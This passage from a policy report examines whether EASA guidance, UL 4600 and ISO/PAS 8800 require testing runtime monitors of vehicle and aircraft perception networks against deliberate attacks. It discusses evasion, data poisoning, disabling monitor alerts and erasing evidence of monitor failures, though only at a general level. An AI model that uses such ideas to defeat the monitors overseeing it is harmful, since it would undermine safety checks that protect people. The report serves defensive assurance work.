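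Attackers may also work through the companies that build and maintain the system. EASA points applicants to EU regulations, one of which has applied since October 2025, that set information security requirements for approved organisations. These requirements matter for monitors because a supplier's employee who can alter the training images may be able to corrupt both the network and its OOD detector. EASA also wants applicants to protect the integrity of data collected in service, since an attacker could otherwise remove the evidence that a monitor had failed.

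### NPA 2025-07 and proposed Issue 03

EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, should give these objectives a firmer legal basis. EASA says they respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act, which includes Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and other attacks specific to AI, and calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate".

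A runtime monitor could be one way to detect such attacks, though Article 15 does not name monitors or set a detection rate. EASA's summary of the notice mentions neither monitors nor attacks. The proposal could therefore require some defence against evasion without settling how much credit to give a monitor.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) separates errors with natural causes from errors caused by an adversary. A monitor's test report needs the same division, because a single "robustness" figure could hide a poor result against deliberately altered images behind a good result in fog.

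The proposed Issue 03 seems to change less on this point, since EASA does not mention new security objectives among its additions. According to mefby, the applicant performs the full security assessment for every application, even a minor one, whereas the depth of AI assurance varies with criticality.

A deliberate attack could do more harm at Level 3, however, because a remote supervisor who waits for alerts can't help if the attacker has stopped the monitor from sending them.

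In its September 2026 paper, EASA groups cyber threats with data drift and degraded performance in a single question for authorities to ask about monitoring after deployment. But drift and attacks can look different in service data. An attack on a single approach would barely change the result of the snow rule described earlier, which is applied to many approaches together.

### UL 4600: attacks inside the safety case

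UL 4600 calls for the safety case to address security where it affects safety, and leaves detailed security engineering to other standards. It also covers misleading sensor data, which either the weather or an attacker can cause. Because the developer chooses the form of the argument, how the safety case treats attacks on a monitor depends mostly on what the developer claims.

Suppose the safety case claims that the monitor catches 90 per cent of the pedestrian detector's hazardous errors. The existence of attackers is a reason to doubt this claim, or what Bloomfield and colleagues call a "defeater". The developer can either narrow the claim to natural conditions and deal with attacks elsewhere in the argument, or keep the broad claim and provide evidence from people who tried to defeat the monitor. If the developer does neither, an assessor has good grounds to reject the argument.

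Developers can exclude conditions such as snow or unpaved roads from the operational design domain (ODD). This can work for heavy snow because a car can recognise it and stop. Excluding attacks is harder because the car would have to recognise an altered sign to stay within the ODD, and the attacker is trying to prevent that recognition.

Adding attacks to the vehicle's total risk is harder still. In simplified form, the risk from one kind of attack is:

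risk = attacks per hour × (1 − share the monitor catches under attack) × chance of harm

The developer can estimate the middle term by hiring people to attack the monitor. But the number of attacks per hour depends on what people decide to do, and a year without attacks is weak evidence about the next year. If somebody publishes a working attack, the rate could rise overnight. UL 4600's safety performance indicators could reveal that attacks had begun, but here too the developer would need an outside record of the monitor's misses.

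### ISO/PAS 8800 and the cybersecurity standard

ISO states that ISO/PAS 8800 addresses risks due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements, a list that does not include attacks. Carmakers normally deal with attacks under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. ISO's summary of how ISO/PAS 8800 relates to five other publications, including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, does not cover ISO/SAE 21434. No heading in the published contents list mentions security, attacks or adversarial inputs.

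By contrast, *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, from the trade publication Automotive IQ, says that the specification addresses cybersecurity and emphasises protection against malicious attacks. The specification's headings show no clause or annex dedicated to security, whereas data, verification and safety analysis each have a full clause. A clause could still contain a remark or cross-reference on security that the headings don't show.

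ISO's scope arguably covers evasion attacks indirectly. If a small change to a sign makes the detector miss it, the weakness is in the detector whether a vandal or peeling paint caused the change, so the wrong output would be an output insufficiency. ISO's August 2024 draft has a heading on "robust learning" among its training measures, and ISO refers readers to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on the robustness of neural networks. A developer could use either to justify tests with altered images, but an assessor would have trouble insisting on those tests based on the scope alone.

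#### How far robustness tests reach

The BSI stop-sign example shows what a developer might do without a specific requirement on attacks. Hawkins uses DeepCert, which combines test results with formal verification, to find the haze level at which the sign detector fails. Finding that level is more demanding than testing the detector on a fixed set of foggy pictures.

It still examines only the kinds of change that the engineers named beforehand. Haze is measured on a single scale, whereas an attacker can change many parts of an image independently. The detector could tolerate haze up to 0.5 and fail on a much smaller change of another kind. An attacker could also place marks on a sign that look like minor damage, which the monitor may well have learned to treat as normal.

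Hawkins lists methods from ISO 26262 for choosing test cases, including boundary value analysis and "error guessing" based on knowledge or experience. An experienced tester might add a test for a sign that someone has tampered with. That would be sensible, but error guessing depends on the tester's imagination and is not a search for inputs that defeat the monitor.

#### Data and borrowed models

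In the same example, staff check the accuracy of the image labels by random sampling. This works well for ordinary mistakes, which are spread through the data, but it can miss poisoning. If an attacker has altered 50 of the 52,000 images and staff sample 500, there is about a 62 per cent chance that the sample contains none of the altered images.

The team also starts from a neural network previously used in an autonomous truck. Hawkins justifies this by the similarity of the two driving tasks, which is a reasonable safety argument. A security team would also ask who had access to the truck's neural network and whether anyone had tampered with it. Hawkins notes that the example does not cover every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800, so the specification may address attacks even though the example does not.

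Developers must report known limitations to the vehicle engineers, so the safety process can cover some attacks. A developer who knows that certain altered signs defeat both the detector and its monitor could report this, and the vehicle engineers could then involve the security team. This only works if somebody has looked for the weakness.

### Three questions for each document

The claim that the documents leave a gap depends on three separate points: whether they require the developer to attack the monitor as well as the network, whether they specify if coverage measured in natural conditions counts as evidence of protection against attacks, and whether they name the person who must make the safety and security arguments consistent.

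| Document | Must the developer attack the monitor? | Does natural coverage count against attacks? | Who reconciles safety and security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's Issue 02 | Partly: a learned monitor should face adversarial tests, and a monitor used as a security control needs verification | Not stated | The applicant, with the authority reviewing both |
| UL 4600 | Only if the developer's claim needs it | The developer has to argue that it does | The developer, with the independent assessor checking the argument |
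| ISO/PAS 8800 | No heading or scope statement calls for it | Not stated | Left to vehicle-level engineering |

EASA's guidance comes closest to requiring that the monitor be tested against deliberate attacks. If the applicant names the OOD detector as a control against evasion under IS-02, IS-03 requires evidence that it works against that threat. Realistic evidence would have to include tests with attackers who know about the detector, although IS-03 doesn't specify how much they should know. If the applicant presents the same detector only as a safety monitor, IS-03 doesn't clearly apply to it, so how hard anyone tries to defeat the detector could depend on how the applicant labels it.

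None of the three documents gives a rule for the second point. This is perhaps the most serious omission, because a reader who is told only that the monitor "catches 90 per cent of hazardous errors" can easily miss that the figure applies only when nobody is trying to cause such errors.

The third point is only partly a gap. In aviation, one authority certifies the whole product, so the safety and security evidence at least reaches the same organisation. For cars, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain communication between their functional safety and cybersecurity teams, but it does not specify which team must withdraw or change a claim when their arguments conflict.

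### The reply that security has its own process

People who write safety standards can reply that they left attacks out on purpose, because security specialists have their own standards and methods, threats change faster than a safety standard can, and two sets of requirements for the same problem might contradict each other. According to BSI's *Road vehicles cybersecurity engineering*, ISO/SAE 21434 covers managing cybersecurity risk for a vehicle's electronic systems, components and interfaces from concept to decommissioning. That includes a camera, its neural network and its monitor.

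A carmaker that follows ISO/SAE 21434 carries out a threat analysis and risk assessment, which should include the camera if an attack on it could cause harm. This answers the complaint that nobody has to consider attacks on a car's perception.

However, an assessor can't turn to the cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, for the attack tests that ISO/PAS 8800 lacks. BSI notes that the standard does not prescribe specific technology or solutions. *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), from the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, describes the standard's requirements on verification and validation as "very high-level". A technical report, ISO/SAE TR 8477, should add guidance, but it will be informative only.

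Safety and security standards also measure different things. Safety engineers work with rates, such as one hazardous error in 10,000 hours. Security engineers usually judge how feasible an attack is from factors such as the time, skill and equipment it takes. HORIBA MIRA also describes a cybersecurity assurance level, which determines how thorough the development work should be, and a target attack feasibility, which applies to a specific control. An engineer can't multiply "low feasibility" by a 10 per cent miss rate to get a number of accidents, so someone has to explain in words how the two assessments fit together.

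If nobody reads both the safety team's and the security team's documents, each team may rely on the other. Suppose the safety team claims 90 per cent coverage for the pedestrian monitor and assumes that the security team has dealt with attacks. The security team sees that figure in the design and rates an evasion attack as hard to carry out. Each document looks complete to its own reviewer, but nobody has tried to defeat the monitor. It matters that one named person has the job of reading both, because that person would notice the problem quickly.

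The European Commission's AI Office, which helps to enforce the AI Act, also tells organisations to treat cybersecurity as an integral part of developing an AI system, "not a separate domain" (AI Office, 2025, slides for an ENISA webinar). A carmaker could do this without merging the two standards. The safety team could state that its coverage figure assumes no attacker, and the security team could take that assumption into account when testing the monitor.

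A draft European standard may eventually help with those tests. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the draft covers "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake", along with poisoning and other attacks, and provides objective criteria for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a given security goal. The draft has been at the public enquiry stage since May 2026. It supports the AI Act, whose requirements apply to cars and aircraft mainly through their own sector laws. An assessor could still use the draft's criteria, but a developer who had followed only ISO/PAS 8800 could reasonably object that they were not required.
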